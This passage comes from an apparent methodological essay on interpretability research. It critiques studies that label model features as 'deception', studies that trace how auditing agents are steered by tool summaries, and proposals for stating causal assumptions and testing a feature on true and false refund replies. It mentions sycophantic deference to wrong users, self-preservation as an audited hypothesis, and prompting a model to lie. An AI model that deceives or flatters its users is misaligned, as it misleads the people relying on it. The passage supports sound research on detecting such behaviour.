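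Sheshadri and colleagues measured how a tool can redirect an investigation. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. Agents with summaries found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents without them. But they found another, concern for animal welfare, in only 37, compared with 60. So several agents with the same summaries could agree on a false lead, or all miss the same behaviour.

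Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied a case similar to the refund case in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave a small Qwen model a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden and then asked for it. They counted the reply as deceptive if the model withheld the word. They traced attribution graphs from words such as "hidden" to features about secrecy or concealment, and kept a feature if steering it flipped the reply. This gave them 112 "deception features", all from one set of transcoders.

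They then steered with the ten most common of these features on their 100 prompts. Turning the ten down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Every feature on the list had already passed a steering test, so this result is much less impressive than it looks. The control groups came from the other 102 features on the list, so they show that the ten were unusually strong for that list but not how the ten compare with the rest of the dictionary. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may be biased and that steering cannot rule this out.

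One of their results also counts against the label "deception". Turning up the ten features should have made the model more secretive, but it made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously withheld it. A model that keeps a secret because it was told to is also not obviously deceiving anyone, so "confidentiality" would explain the successful results at least as well.

A simple remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and test them on another, alongside features that nobody selected. Researchers should also report every feature and prompt they tried, because readers usually cannot tell from a paper. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that rerun the code of interpretability projects. In one project, an AI researcher had reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, using only a subset of the examples,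 but the rerun gave 0.72. Across 30 projects, the full system agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code.

### Stating the assumptions

Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the data would support that claim. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose the same practice for interpretability, with five requirements:

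- State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- Name the strategy that supports the causal claim.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section.
- For each core assumption, test it, measure how much it matters or say what finding would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Steering with an SAE feature assumes, among other things, that the dictionary's directions are the model's own. Lin and Liu point out that a change in the model's behaviour doesn't test this assumption.

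An audit of ten well-known papers found that none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five used a validation score as causal support without separating the two, and three more partly did so. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person coded it. A larger audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this is very weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. The two coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had disclosed assumptions.

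Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, and they reply that papers without causal claims would be exempt. The second is that formal rules are premature, and they reply that authors may use any causal framework and need only state what their experiments already assume. The third and most serious is that authors would paste in boilerplate. Lin and Liu want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but the requirement to say what would count against an assumption is probably the better safeguard, because the answer is harder to copy from another paper.

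*Case Study*, a web page that assesses SAE features by standards from several sciences, recommends looking for *convergent validity*, or agreement between different methods. It argues that a feature's strongest examples cannot confirm its label, because the label came from those examples. Better evidence would be that the feature matches a probe or an analysis of the model's weights, and that it stays inactive on near misses such as sarcasm and fiction. Its table of possible comparisons between methods gives a result only for the one between two SAE seeds. Makelov and colleagues had already compared SAEs with supervised directions, however, so the claim that no comparisons across methods exist is too strong. They also tested whether SAE features picked out the same concepts, and found many that closely matched values of the three properties or combinations of them, though they call this part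 exploratory.

### A cheap test of the "deception" label

The researchers in the refund case could start by listing what their three results share.

| Shared part | How it could mislead them | A check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | One feature mixes deception and reassurance | A direction from averages of balanced examples |
| Refund prompt | The lie is also comforting | Prompts that separate lying from comforting |
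| Label | The researchers look only for changes in honesty | Graders who don't know the label |
| Choice of feature | They picked one with a strong path to the answer | New prompts, and features that nobody selected |

The easiest useful check is for the researchers to keep the dictionary and read the feature's activation on replies they know to be true or false, which requires no training or steering. Each prompt would include the customer's refund record, so they would know whether a reply was false and whether the model had the information to answer correctly. They would collect 40 replies of each of four types and write down their predictions before looking at the feature.

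| Reply | "Deception" predicts | "Reassurance" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| False and comforting | Active | Active |
| False and cold | Active | Inactive |
| True and comforting | Inactive | Active |
| True and cold | Inactive | Inactive |

The model being studied should write the replies, with an incentive to lie where necessary, because a feature that is active on stories about swindlers may be inactive when the model itself lies. A language model could sort the replies by tone, as long as it isn't given the feature's label.

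If the feature is active in 36 of the 40 true and comforting replies but in only 3 of the 40 false and cold ones, the researchers should drop the label "deception", however well the three tools agreed. Its activity on comforting truths is much stronger evidence against the label than its inactivity on cold lies, since a more specific feature might have absorbed those lies.

If the feature passes, the researchers can use averages over half of the same replies to compute a direction for lying. They can then compare how well that direction and the feature detect lies in the other half.
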